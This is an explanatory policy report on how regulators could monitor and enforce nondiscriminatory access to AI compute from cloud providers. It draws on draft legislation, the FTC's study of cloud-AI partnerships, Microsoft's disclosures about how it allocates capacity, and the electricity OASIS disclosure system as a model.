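# Monitoring and enforcing compute-access obligations

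## What a compute-access obligation requires and what must be checked

A compute-access obligation is a legal duty on a cloud provider to supply AI computing capacity to outside customers without unfair discrimination, even when those customers compete with the provider's own AI business. Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Data centres house them by the thousand. Lawmakers long ago imposed similar duties on railways, telegraph companies, telephone networks and electricity grids. In the United States, the duty to provide access to compute exists only as draft text.

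### How developers rent compute

Most AI developers rent at least part of their compute. Three providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, took 66% of worldwide cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint for federal legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They also run about 60% of the world's AI data centres.

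The simplest way to rent is on demand. The customer requests a machine through a website or a program, pays by the hour or second, and returns it at any time. If no machine is free at that site, the request fails and the customer tries again later. A customer who wants more certainty can reserve by committing in advance, for fixed dates or for a year or more, in exchange for a lower price, guaranteed capacity, or both. A commitment to spend a certain sum may earn a discount without guaranteeing that any accelerator will be free. The biggest developers negotiate dedicated clusters of thousands of accelerators for several years, often before the building exists. As an example of capacity tied to one customer, Ramzanali cites Stargate, a data-centre venture with Oracle and OpenAI among its investors, which was to serve only OpenAI.

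On-demand access and dedicated clusters leave very different evidence. Software refuses an on-demand request instantly and can log the refusal. A provider allocates a dedicated cluster over months of meetings and promises the accelerators to a customer long before they are running.

Large training clusters also need a fast network between accelerators. Training a big model takes more memory and arithmetic than any single accelerator has, so developers split the work over thousands of them. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, then exchanges results with other chips before the next step. Training speed therefore depends on the network as well as the chips. Suppose a step takes 0.8 seconds of arithmetic and 0.2 seconds of exchange. On a network a quarter as fast, the exchange takes 0.8 seconds and the whole step takes 1.6, so the customer gets five-eighths of the training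 for the same number of accelerator-hours. Real systems overlap some of the exchange with the arithmetic, which reduces the loss. Still, ten thousand accelerators spread over twenty sites are not equivalent to ten thousand on one network. Running a finished model usually demands less of the network, since a single server or a small group of them can often answer a user's request.

Providers compete with many of the developers they supply. Google rents out compute and builds the Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI products. All three companies have also invested in their customers. According to Ramzanali, as of September 2025 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Alphabet had invested at least $2 billion in Anthropic for a 14% stake. Smaller providers have similar ties. CoreWeave, which specialises in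 AI, has Nvidia and OpenAI among its investors and Microsoft, OpenAI and Alphabet among its customers.

Under the obligation, an affiliate is any AI developer that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, including its own AI division. A rival customer is one that competes with the provider or an affiliate. When accelerators are scarce, supplying rival customers leaves fewer for affiliates, which gives the provider a reason to put affiliates first. There is some evidence that providers do this. Ramzanali cites a January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, which describes a provider giving a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. The account is one sentence long and names none of the companies, so it illustrates the conduct at issue but is little evidence of how common it is.

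### Access, price and quality of service

Section 102 of the blueprint's model bill, on "cloud neutrality", is the most concrete statement of the duty. It would prohibit a provider from discriminating among "similarly situated users" in three respects.

- **Access** to infrastructure products (servers, storage and networks) and platform products (the same with development tools on top). In practice this means whether a customer gets capacity, how much and when.
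- **Price**, which takes in rates, fees, discounts, trials and any other practice that substantially affects the bill.
- **Quality of service**, which the draft does not elaborate. For a training cluster it would have to include the generation of chip, the speed of the network and the frequency of failures.

The rule counts a provider's affiliates as users. These are businesses that the provider owns or operates, businesses in which it has a beneficial interest or an investment, and businesses with which it has a partnership "or other affiliation". Alphabet's 14% stake in Anthropic would count as an investment under this rule, even though it is below the 25% ownership threshold in the bill's general definition of control.

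Section 102 then bans particular practices outright. When supply is limited, a provider may not prioritise access in a way that favours an affiliate. This ban looks easier to enforce than the general rule because it has no "similarly situated" qualifier. An overseer (the agency, auditor or monitor that checks compliance) would still have to show that the affiliate was treated better than another customer. The draft also forbids volume and committed-spend discounts, free credits for new customers, fees for moving data out, and bundles with unrelated products. Without discounts, checking prices would be much simpler than in today's market, where large customers negotiate in private. The draft leaves open whether a cheaper rate for a three-year reservation is a committed-spend discount.

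Finally, the provider would have to publish its policies on refusing service, all its prices, and its policies on quality of service, including how it prioritises. An overseer could then hold the provider to these published terms, but would not have the facts needed to check compliance, because section 102 does not require a provider to publish how many accelerators are free or to record who asked for them.

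Two limits of the draft affect what must be checked. It contains no separate duty to serve all comers, which Ramzanali treats as a distinct element of neutrality law, so a provider that turned away affiliates and strangers alike would comply. The blueprint also exempts private clouds, meaning infrastructure that a company uses only for itself, such as Meta's AI data centres. Section 102 counts a provider's in-house AI lab as a user, but the provider could build the lab a separate data centre and claim that it is a private cloud. If that argument succeeded, scarce accelerators would be removed from the supply available to other customers before anyone compared how the provider treated its users. The preceding section of the model bill would largely remove this problem by forbidding providers to own AI businesses. Without that ban, a compute-access obligation is harder to police.

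### Bills since introduced

Section 102 is a proposal, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it. The closest bill is Vermont's H.720, the General Assembly's *An act relating to the Cloud Computing Public Utility Act* (2026). It would require providers to supply cloud service "upon reasonable request, and without unjust discrimination", and to file their rates and terms with the state's utility commission. Section 102 has no such duty to serve, but H.720 has a narrower reach. It covers only a "mass-market retail service", which would probably exclude a negotiated cluster of thousands of accelerators. It also presumes that the market is competitive, and that the filed rates are therefore reasonable, until the commission finds otherwise. The bill went to a House committee on 20 January 2026, and a June copy of LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows no later action. A newly elected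 legislature sits in January 2027, so the bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it then.

The bill in Congress closest to a compute-access obligation is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in June 2026. It would stop large online platforms from favouring their own services, and its sponsors describe it as a measure for online retail and apps. Its scope fits cloud providers poorly. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), a platform must have monthly users equal to at least 34% of Americans over the age of 12, whereas the 2022 and 2023 versions could also cover a platform with 100,000 business users. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two other related bills. The GAIN AI Act would make chip exporters certify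 that US buyers had priority, and a defence bill deals with how the military buys cloud services and AI models. Neither would require a provider to treat its customers alike. Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have cloud cases under their own competition laws.

### Questions an overseer can answer

"Do not discriminate" is an instruction to the provider. An overseer needs questions of fact, each with a record that could settle it.

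| Part of the duty | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Was suitable capacity free when the customer asked? | Inventory by site, chip type and date, less commitments and reserves |
| Access | Who asked first? | Dated requests, including those of affiliates |
| Access | How long did each customer wait, and how much did each get? | Dates and sizes of request, offer and delivery |
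| Access | What reason did the provider give for a refusal or delay? | The reason noted at the time, set against the posted policy |
| Price | What did each pay per accelerator-hour after discounts and credits? | Contracts and invoices |
| Quality | Was the delivered cluster equally good? | Chip generation, network speed, outages, measured performance |

An idle accelerator is not necessarily free to rent, because the provider may be holding it as a spare against failures or may have committed it to a customer from next Monday. The useful quantity is available compute capacity, which is the number of accelerators a provider could rent to a new customer at a stated place and time after subtracting commitments and reserves. The provider decides how large the reserves are, so it has considerable influence over this number.

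The rule that requests be served in order has the longest legal history. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee that the 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised to serve customers in the order they came, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", except for government messages in emergencies. New York made this state law in 1848, and Congress applied it to the transcontinental line in 1860. The rule suited telegrams because they were short and similar, and it was clear when a customer had handed one in. The date of a request for a cluster is easier to dispute, because a rival customer may count from its first email to a salesperson and the provider from the signed contract. An affiliate may never make a request, if its needs are budgeted into the provider's construction plans two years ahead. Someone has to decide which event sets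 a customer's place in the queue, and it has to be the same event for rivals and affiliates.

### Why "similarly situated" is the hardest term to check

Four of the six questions in the table compare one customer with another, and the general rule in section 102 protects a customer only against better treatment of someone "similarly situated". The model bill defines nineteen terms but does not define "similarly situated".

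Compute is easy to meter, since a provider can measure how long each accelerator ran and for whom. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers can therefore offer uniform service to everyone. But an accelerator-hour is a unit for billing, and two orders with the same number of accelerator-hours can differ in almost every other way.

Suppose a rival customer asks on 1 March for 4,000 linked accelerators for six months, starting at once. On 10 March an affiliate of the provider asks for 16,000 at the same site for three years. The provider has exactly 16,000 free and gives them all to the affiliate, even though the rival asked first and there was room for its order. The provider replies that the requests were not alike, because the affiliate's was larger, longer and more certain to be paid for, and the rival's would have broken up a block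 that few customers can use whole. All of that may be true, but the provider would say the same if it simply preferred its affiliate.

If an overseer compares only customers that match in every characteristic, nobody can ever prove discrimination, because each large customer is unique. If it matches them only on chip type and date, ordinary commercial differences start to look like violations. Some legitimate characteristics are also linked to affiliation. An affiliate will often be the provider's largest customer with the longest commitment, so a rule that accepts size and length of commitment as good reasons for priority may favour affiliates even if it doesn't mention them. Hardware can have the same effect. Ramzanali notes that Microsoft designed its Maia accelerator in partnership with OpenAI. A developer that helped to shape a chip may really be the customer best suited to it.

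A supplier may cite rivalry itself as the difference that justifies treating a customer differently. In the neighbouring market for AI models, Anthropic curtailed access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a startup that made a coding tool, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"* summarises a later proposal by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, which treats the case as central and applies the same "similarly situated" test to access to models. A supplier could plausibly argue that Windsurf was no longer in the same position as other coding startups once the supplier's main competitor was about to own it. But a compute-access obligation exists largely for the sake of rival customers, so an overseer that accepted rivalry as a relevant difference would have very little left to enforce.

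The solution is to decide which characteristics count before a dispute arises. It is reasonable to count those that affect the provider's costs or what is physically possible: the type of chip, the number of chips that must share a network, the site, the start date and the customer's credit. It is not reasonable to count who owns the customer. The case for counting the contract's size and length is less clear, and neither draft resolves it. H.720 would at least let the utility commission specify by rule which practices are unjust, while section 102 would leave this to be argued case by case.

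The overseer first has to obtain the provider's records, then make the provider publish its available capacity, test whether affiliates and rival customers get the same service, audit individual allocations, hear complaints and penalise breaches. A legislature has to assign an agency to do this work.

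## What providers know that overseers do not

A provider could answer most of the overseer's questions from the systems it uses to bill customers and promise capacity. Outsiders see the totals it chooses to release, mostly to investors. Since investors care about revenue and spending, those totals are given in dollars, gigawatts and growth rates, and rarely in numbers of accelerators.

### What is public and what is not

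The most basic number overseers lack is how many accelerators of each type a provider has installed at each site. Microsoft discloses a good deal of related information, but only enough for a rough estimate. On an earnings call on 28 January, Microsoft (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 it added nearly a gigawatt of capacity and had capital spending of $37.5 billion, about two-thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt is enough for 500,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts, it is enough for more than 700,000. Some of the power also goes to machines without accelerators.

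Capital spending is an even worse guide. In April Microsoft forecast about $190 billion of it for 2026, but some $25 billion of that reflected higher component prices and so bought no extra chips. In July Microsoft (2026) lowered the forecast to about $175 billion, although its plans had not changed, because it had decided to depreciate its buildings over 25 years instead of 15, which moved some data-centre leases out of capital spending. None of these figures shows the share of accelerators working on a given day, which an overseer would need to know to judge how many spares are reasonable.

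Delivery dates are just as vague. In April Microsoft expected to stay short of capacity at least through 2026. When an analyst asked in January about two large sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, chief financial officer Amy Hood said they were multiyear deliveries and advised against focusing on particular locations. In July the company reported that it had nearly halved the time from the arrival of new GPUs to their first use in its largest regions, but it did not give either time. A rival customer who is told that no capacity will be free until June has no way to check whether that is true.

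Only the outlines of contracts are public. Providers post list prices and some standard discounts, and listed companies report the total value of business they have signed but not yet delivered. Microsoft's total was $625 billion in January, with OpenAI accounting for about 45%. That figure covers software as well as compute. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, also said that some of the company's largest customers had bought GPUs for the chips' entire useful life, so an accelerator can be unavailable to other customers from the day it is switched on. Outsiders cannot see which accelerators are committed this way, what the customers pay, or whether their contracts give them priority for later deliveries.

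The provider's internal use is even harder for overseers to see, because it involves no contract with an outsider. An accelerator that runs Microsoft's Copilot assistant contributes to the revenue of the company's office software, while one that trains an experimental model appears only as a research expense. Microsoft has publicly described its order of priorities but has not published how many accelerators each use receives.

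Nobody outside the provider sees the whole queue. Each customer knows when it asked and what it got, but not who else was waiting.

Providers' reasons for refusing customers are the hardest thing for overseers to see. A customer whose on-demand request fails learns only that there is no capacity, not whether the accelerators were broken, in reserve, promised to someone else or in use by the provider itself. In a negotiated deal, the customer hears the salesperson's explanation, which may differ from the real reason. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as telling investors in October 2025 that the company had to fund its own research and models, and that turning down some business felt better the day after. Nadella did not identify the business or say whether any of it came from rivals. A customer turned away for this reason might well have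 heard only that capacity was short.

### What compulsory orders uncovered

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the closest look that any US agency has published. It is a staff study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 the commission sent the five companies compulsory orders for information. The companies supplied documents and answers until September, and the commission published the report on 17 January 2025.

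The FTC summarized its orders as covering five subjects: the agreements and the reasons for them, their practical effects, their effect on competition, competition for AI inputs, and what the companies had told other governments. The list does not include a record of each request for accelerators and its outcome. The study therefore contains contracts and internal correspondence, but nothing that staff could have used to compare how long affiliates and rival customers waited.

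In an internal document, an employee of one provider complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". According to the document, steep discounts were to blame because they drove customers to hoard. In another document, from 2023, a provider admitted that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed bursts of GPU capacity to train or adapt a model but could not commit to long deals.

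The third piece comes from the press, where developers reported waiting months for accelerators on the major clouds. One said access was impossible without an existing contract or advance payment. These waits must have begun by 7 April 2023, when the article the FTC cites was published, though the FTC dates them to late 2023.

This is good evidence that big customers with long commitments got scarce accelerators and small ones went without. It is weaker evidence that providers favoured their affiliates. The published part of the first document does not say whether the "few large customers" were the provider's partners. The startups in the second document lost out because they could not sign long contracts, and a provider with no AI business of its own might have turned them away too. Staff said only that the partnerships' large needs may at times have left little for others. Establishing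 favouritism would require comparing an affiliate with a rival customer that wanted similar amounts for similar periods.

The orders produced more information about contract terms. Some partners received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, which were already large. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off some GPU machines for a three-year commitment. But staff had not asked what other large customers paid under private deals, so they could not tell whether partners got better terms than a non-partner of the same size would have. Asking the same three providers for those prices would have helped settle this.

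The documents also show that an affiliate's needs can enter a provider's plans without a formal request. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs, and the documents describe providers using such knowledge to decide where to build data centres and what to put in them. According to another document, the provider could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. So at least one provider assumed when it invested that the infrastructure would have other uses, which matters if a provider later argues in a dispute that a cluster built for an affiliate suits nobody else.

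Providers also know how to define equal treatment when they want it for themselves. One told the FTC that it had sought "parity" in access to its partner's models. It wanted to receive new models and updates at the same time as the developer's own service, with the same features, support, terms, regional availability and pricing. It also wanted equal pay for salespeople and equal marketing. A developer seeking equal access to compute could ask for similar commitments.

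Heavy redaction limits the use of this evidence. The FTC anonymised or combined the companies' information to protect trade secrets. The published document on hoarding omits the provider's name, the size of the discounts and the product they applied to. A reader cannot tell whether it came from the same company as the document on startups. A rejected customer could not use either document to support a complaint.

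Staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law, and said their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Two commissioners still thought the report went too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because the company documents added valuable detail. But he dissented from the report's fifth section, on possible effects of the partnerships, calling it speculation based on a quick and narrow study, and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also dissented from that section, but said the report gave the public a more detailed picture of the partnerships than it had before. Each joined the other's statement.

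The allocation evidence is in the section they rejected. Their objection is strong against predictions about competition, and staff concede much of it by hedging. It is weaker against the quoted documents, in which providers described their own shortages at the time. The study was also too narrow to support the opposite conclusion, that providers treated everyone fairly.

After a year of compulsory orders, FTC staff still had an open question about how providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. They listed it among matters for future study in a blog post published with the report. An overseer would need the answer to judge whether an affiliate had early notice of free capacity.

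### Who gets new accelerators in 2026

The multi-month waits of 2023 are over, but demand has grown enormously along with supply. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that it had added another gigawatt of capacity in a single quarter and planned to roughly double its total in two years, but it still could not meet demand. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that by the autumn Microsoft's Azure cloud was growing at 48% a year, with quarterly sales of $33.2 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is in a similar position. In July, Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows* (2026) reported that Alphabet's executives described supply as constrained and expected little relief soon.

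Providers therefore still have to choose who gets new accelerators. On the January call, Hood said Microsoft first covers the growing use of its own Copilot products for office work and programming, then supplies its research and development teams, including the AI specialists it has been hiring. Azure's customers get "the remainder". Azure's revenue had grown by 39% over the year, or 38% excluding currency movements. Hood said growth would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

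This is the clearest public statement of allocation policy from a large provider, but it is much less detailed than an allocation record. "Over 40" could mean 41 or 48, and revenue growth depends on prices and on how early in the quarter the chips started work, so nobody can convert the difference into a number of accelerators. The order of priority is still clear. Hood was describing what is currently an ordinary business decision, but if section 102 of Ramzanali's model bill were law, an overseer would want to know whether that decision breached the ban on favouring affiliates when supply is limited.

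Nadella defended the policy on the same call, arguing that a new Copilot subscriber is as valuable to Microsoft as a new Azure customer and that compute for research is an investment in later products. While supply is short, Microsoft tries to allocate capacity to build the portfolio with the best lifetime value. This is a reasonable way to run a company with several businesses, but it means that the expected profit from Microsoft's own products helps determine how much compute a rival customer can rent.

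Some of Azure's remainder is also unavailable to unaffiliated customers. OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large investment, accounts for much of the company's undelivered business. Anthropic made a large commitment to Azure in November 2025, and by July 2026 Microsoft was reporting a $3.2 billion gain on an investment in Anthropic. One developer can thus be an affiliate of Amazon, Google and Microsoft while its models compete with those of all three. An overseer would have to keep a dated list of each provider's affiliates, because a customer can become or cease to be an affiliate between requesting compute and receiving it.

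An analyst asked on the April call how Microsoft would divide its growing capacity between its own products and outside customers, and whether there was a general framework. Hood gave no split, but said that the competing pressures would persist and that the company would try to balance them. Alphabet has described its approach differently, also without numbers. According to MarketBeat, chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts in 2026 that the company uses long-range planning and a "robust ROIC framework" to divide compute among model training, products such as Search and YouTube, and cloud customers. ROIC is return on invested capital, the profit that a project earns on the money put into it. To apply such a framework, Alphabet must estimate the return on each use of its compute, so it probably has an internal record of the division.

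### Why asking the provider is not enough

An overseer could require each provider to report the missing numbers, but the provider knows how they will be used and could tailor its answers. Economists call this a problem of hidden information. The standard treatment is David Baron and Roger Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), in which a regulator wants to set a monopolist's price but only the monopolist knows its costs.

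In a simplified version, an accelerator-hour costs the provider either $2 or $3, with equal probability, and only the provider knows which. If the regulator sets the price at whatever cost the provider reports, a $2 provider will report $3 and make a profit of $1 an hour. The regulator can do better by announcing in advance a price for each possible report, together with a lump sum that it will pay or charge, chosen so that telling the truth is at least as profitable as lying. A $2 provider that reports $3 gains $1 on every hour it sells, so the regulator must let it earn that much for reporting $2.

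The regulator can reduce this cost of honesty by making the lie less attractive. It sets the price after a $3 report above $3. Customers then buy fewer hours, and a dishonest provider has fewer hours on which to earn its extra dollar. The best price is:

price after a high report = H + (1 − a) × [p / (1 − p)] × (H − L)

Here H and L are the high and low costs, p is the probability that the cost is low, and a is the weight the regulator gives to the provider's profit, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as it gives to customers' gains). With equal probabilities and no weight on profit, the price is $4. Customers of a provider whose cost really is $3 therefore pay $1 above cost, only because the regulator could not rule out that the provider was lying.

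An overseer of a compute-access obligation would face the same problem with quantities. A provider with 100,000 accelerators might need to keep 4% idle as spares but report that it needs 10%. If the overseer accepts that figure, 6,000 accelerators are left out of the capacity counted as available, and the provider can quietly lend them to an affiliate. The overseer probably has no power to pay providers lump sums for honest reports, so its practical remedy is independent evidence. In the formula, halving the gap between the high and low costs halves the overcharge. Similarly, failure records showing that between 3% and 5% of accelerators are usually out of service would leave the provider little room to claim 10%.

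### When degrading a rival's service pays

A provider that wants to hold back a rival could charge it more. If the provider can set any price, this is usually the better method, because the provider collects the extra money. A slow network or a three-month delay harms the rival just as surely but earns the provider no direct revenue.

Randolph Beard, David Kaserman and John Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, modelled a dominant supplier that also competes with its customers, and traced its incentive to sabotage them to regulation of its price. A supplier that cannot profit from a rival through the price loses less when the rival buys less, and poor service becomes its remaining way to hold the rival back. Nicholas Economides (1998), in *The Incentive for Non-Price Discrimination by an Input Monopolist*, likewise found that a monopoly supplier with a subsidiary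 in its customers' market can gain by raising their costs through poor service. The practical concern at the time was that local telephone companies controlled the lines their long-distance competitors needed.

If a law required compute providers to charge equal prices, and the overseer checked only invoices, providers would have more reason than they do now to delay service or lower its quality.

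Whether a provider profits from degrading a rival's service depends on how much it loses in rentals and how much it gains through its affiliate. Suppose a rival rents 100 accelerator-hours at $3 each, and each hour costs the provider $2, so the provider makes a profit of $100. The provider then degrades the service until the rival gives up those hours and loses the business they supported. Some of that business moves to the affiliate, which needs one accelerator-hour for every hour it replaces. On each of those hours, the provider and affiliate together make $4 in profit, $1 on the compute and $3 on the AI service. A provider that owns the whole affiliate gets the full $4, while one with a 14% stake, like Alphabet's in Anthropic, gets $1 plus 14% of $3, or $1.42.

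| Provider's stake in affiliate | Share of lost business that moves to affiliate | Result with spare accelerators | Result when every accelerator is in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | gains $60 | gains $120 |
| 100% | 20% | loses $20 | gains $60 |
| 14% | 40% | loses $43.20 | gains $16.80 |

If the provider has spare accelerators, it gives up the whole $100, and any hours the affiliate does not need sit idle. A provider that owns all of the affiliate breaks even if a quarter of the rival's business moves to the affiliate, while one with a 14% stake would need about 70% to move. Degrading the rival's service therefore loses money when the provider's stake is small, when users see the affiliate's product as a poor substitute, or when the rival can switch providers and keep its users.

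The last column assumes that other customers are waiting to rent whatever the affiliate does not use, at the same $3. The provider then sacrifices almost nothing, since it still earns at least $1 on every hour. The shortage makes two losing cases profitable. The numbers are invented, but losing a customer costs any provider less when another is ready to take its place. Providers' statements in 2026 suggest that customers are waiting for many accelerators. Microsoft reported in July that it quickly sold the extra capacity it had freed during the quarter.

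Two things weaken the case that providers behave this way. The telephone companies had a monopoly on local lines, whereas a cloud customer can choose among three large providers and many smaller ones. Providers also have a reputation to protect. Microsoft's cloud earned nearly 90% of its revenue in the year to June 2026 from customers other than the leading model developers, and some of those customers would take notice if Microsoft withheld compute from a competitor.

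Leaving a provider can be slow, however. FTC staff note that Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that has written software for those chips must rewrite part of it to move. They also cite the public record of OpenAI's code, which suggests that the company was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after it agreed to do so. During a shortage, a rival that is ready to leave may also find no other provider with a large enough cluster free.

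A provider can produce the results in the last column without intending any harm. If an accelerator-hour earns $4 in its own product and $1 as a rental, a provider that puts scarce accelerators to their most profitable use will move them from rival customers to the affiliate. Its staff might never mention a rival in emails or meeting notes. Overseers would find the unequal treatment only by comparing what each customer asked for with what it received.

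## How electricity's public capacity system works and how it performed

US electricity regulators had much the same problem in the 1990s and tried to solve it by making utilities disclose information. Since late 1996, utilities that own interstate transmission lines have had to post the lines' spare capacity on a website called the Open Access Same-Time Information System (OASIS), take requests for that capacity there, and give a reason when they refuse one. OASIS is a working model for a public record of available compute capacity, with useful lessons in both its rules and its failures.

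### Lines and power plants under one owner

For decades after Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, most US utilities built their own power plants and lines and sold electricity with delivery included, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2007), which regulates interstate transmission. Independent companies later built their own plants but had to send their power over lines owned by the utilities they hoped to undersell.

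Suppose a town can buy power from the local utility's plant at $40 a megawatt-hour or from an independent plant at $30, but the independent plant can reach the town only over the utility's line. If the utility says the line is full, the town pays $40, and neither the town nor the independent plant can check whether that is true.

Order 888, one of two linked orders FERC issued on 24 April 1996, required utilities to sell transmission as a separate service on standard terms. Moot (2005), in *Whither Order No. 888?*, describes its aim as giving competitors access to the grid on equal terms with the utilities. FERC had already separated delivery from sales in this way for natural gas pipelines.

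FERC's Order 889, *Open Access Same-Time Information System* (1996), requires a utility to give outsiders the transmission information that its own employees use when they buy and sell power, and to give it to everyone at the same time. This can be fair even when the information is an hour old, as long as nobody saw it earlier. FERC had planned to call the website a "Real-Time Information Network" but dropped the name partly because most postings would not be in real time.

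Utilities had about six months to start. FERC estimated that the rule would cost each of 140 organisations an average of $189,750 a year and require about 2,300 hours of work a year, a little more than one full-time job. FERC assumed that neighbours would share websites and expected 20 to 35 sites in total. It made these estimates before anyone had built a site, so they are rough at best.

### What utilities post

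The rules are in Title 18, Part 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Open Access Same-Time Information Systems*. The government's online edition, the eCFR, has the text as of June 2026.

Utilities post their figures by path, a route across the grid in one direction. They must post figures for every connection between two neighbouring control areas (regions in which one operator balances supply and demand) and for any path that a customer asks to see. They must also do so for any path where they have denied, cut or interrupted service for more than 24 hours in the past year, so a utility that repeatedly refuses service on an obscure path eventually has to publish the figures for it.

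For each path, the utility posts the total capacity, the amount still for sale and the safety margins, all in megawatts. The rules are stricter for a "constrained" path, which is one where the amount for sale has been a quarter of the total or less in the past week, or is likely to fall that low in the next week. For these paths, the utility must post hourly figures for the week ahead, daily figures for up to 30 days and monthly figures for a year. It must update them when someone reserves capacity, when service ends, or when its estimate changes by more than 10%.

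If the monthly or yearly capacity for sale on a constrained path stays at zero for six months, the utility must post a written explanation of the specific reason. It must do the same if those figures change because the path's total capacity changed by more than 10%.

Utilities also post their prices, and they may announce a discount only on OASIS, where all customers can see it. After each deal, the utility posts the price, quantity and duration, and whether the buyer was an affiliate or the utility's own sales department. All of this is private for large cloud contracts today.

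### How a request works

To send 150 megawatts to a city throughout July, an independent power producer enters a request on OASIS. The record shows when the request arrived and its place in any queue. The utility must post the request before responding to it.

If the utility cannot tell immediately whether the grid can carry the power, it does a system impact study to simulate the effect on the grid. A facilities study may follow to work out what new equipment the request would need. Each study has a target of 60 days. The record then shows whether the utility accepted or denied the request, or the customer withdrew it.

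A utility that denies a request must give the reason in its reply and keep the supporting evidence, including records of the relevant equipment's condition, for five years. The customer and FERC's staff can ask to see this evidence. If the utility offers to run its system differently to accommodate the request, it must post the offer to all customers at the same time.

The utility's sales department also has to file a request on the OASIS website when it wants to rely on a new power plant to serve the utility's own customers. There may be no such record of an affiliate's needs for compute.

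Part 37 sets different periods for different records:

| Record | Who can see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Posted capacity figures | Anyone using OASIS, for 20 days | Five years, on request |
| Log of requests and deals | Anyone using OASIS, for 90 days | Five years, on request |
| Data behind the figures for a constrained path | Anyone who asks | Six months |
| Evidence for a refusal | The customer and FERC's staff, on request | Five years |
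| Impact and planning studies | Anyone who asks | Five years |

Under these retention periods, an investigator can still get the capacity figure that a utility posted after a year has passed, but the utility may have deleted the data used to calculate it. Utilities keep the evidence for individual refusals longer, which helps customers who asked for capacity and were refused, but not those who saw zero capacity posted on the website and never asked.

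### Why transmission and sales staff work apart

Publishing information to everyone at once achieves little if a utility's traders can get it earlier by telephone. For example, a trader who hears from the control room that a broken line will return to service at noon can reserve its capacity, or buy cheap power on the other side of the line, before any competitor knows.

Order 889 therefore required utilities to separate the employees who run the lines from those who sell power, though a utility could keep both businesses. Sales staff had to get their information about the grid from OASIS, as outsiders did. In a later order, FERC said it considered both OASIS and these rules of conduct necessary to remedy discrimination.

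The conduct rules have since moved to Part 358 of the same title, but Part 37 still requires utilities to post notices of staff transfers and a log of each time they used their discretion under the terms of service. Equivalent rules for cloud providers would be relevant to a question FTC staff left open about information-sharing between the providers' teams.

Separation is much less disruptive than breaking up a company, but it depends on employees keeping information confidential. FERC (2010) reviewed every incident in which employees of Entergy, a large southern utility, had disclosed non-public transmission information to marketing staff. It listed no violations of this kind among its findings, although it found many other problems at Entergy.

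### How utilities calculate spare capacity

The most important number on OASIS is available transfer capability (ATC), the capacity on a path that is left to sell. In its basic form:

ATC = TTC − ETC − TRM − CBM

- **TTC, total transfer capability,** is the most power that the network can reliably move from one area to another under specified conditions.
- **ETC, existing transmission commitments,** covers contracts already signed and the capacity that the utility needs for "native load", its own retail customers.
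- **TRM, the transmission reliability margin,** is a cushion for uncertainty, for example about demand or about which lines will be in service.
- **CBM, the capacity benefit margin,** is capacity held back so that companies serving retail customers can import power from neighbours if their own plants fall short.

The table applies the formula to an invented path, using two sets of estimates for the same month.

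| Megawatts | First estimate | More cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total transfer capability | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Existing contracts | 250 | 250 |
| Needs of the utility's own customers | 400 | 500 |
| Transmission reliability margin | 50 | 80 |
| Capacity benefit margin | 100 | 170 |
| **Available transfer capability** | **200** | **0** |

The plant that wants 150 megawatts gets its July service under the first estimate, but under the cautious one the utility refuses the request, citing "no capacity", which agrees with the posted figure. The lines are the same in both cases, but the utility has assumed that its customers will need 25% more and that it should keep more in reserve. It could defend each change by pointing to a hot summer or an ageing plant.

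Small changes in the inputs can change ATC a lot, because it is what remains after several large subtractions. A 5% error in this path's total capacity is 50 megawatts, or a quarter of the amount for sale. A utility can also count one risk several times. It might raise its demand forecast in case July is hot, widen the reliability margin in case the forecast is too low, and increase the capacity benefit margin in case plants fail in the heat.

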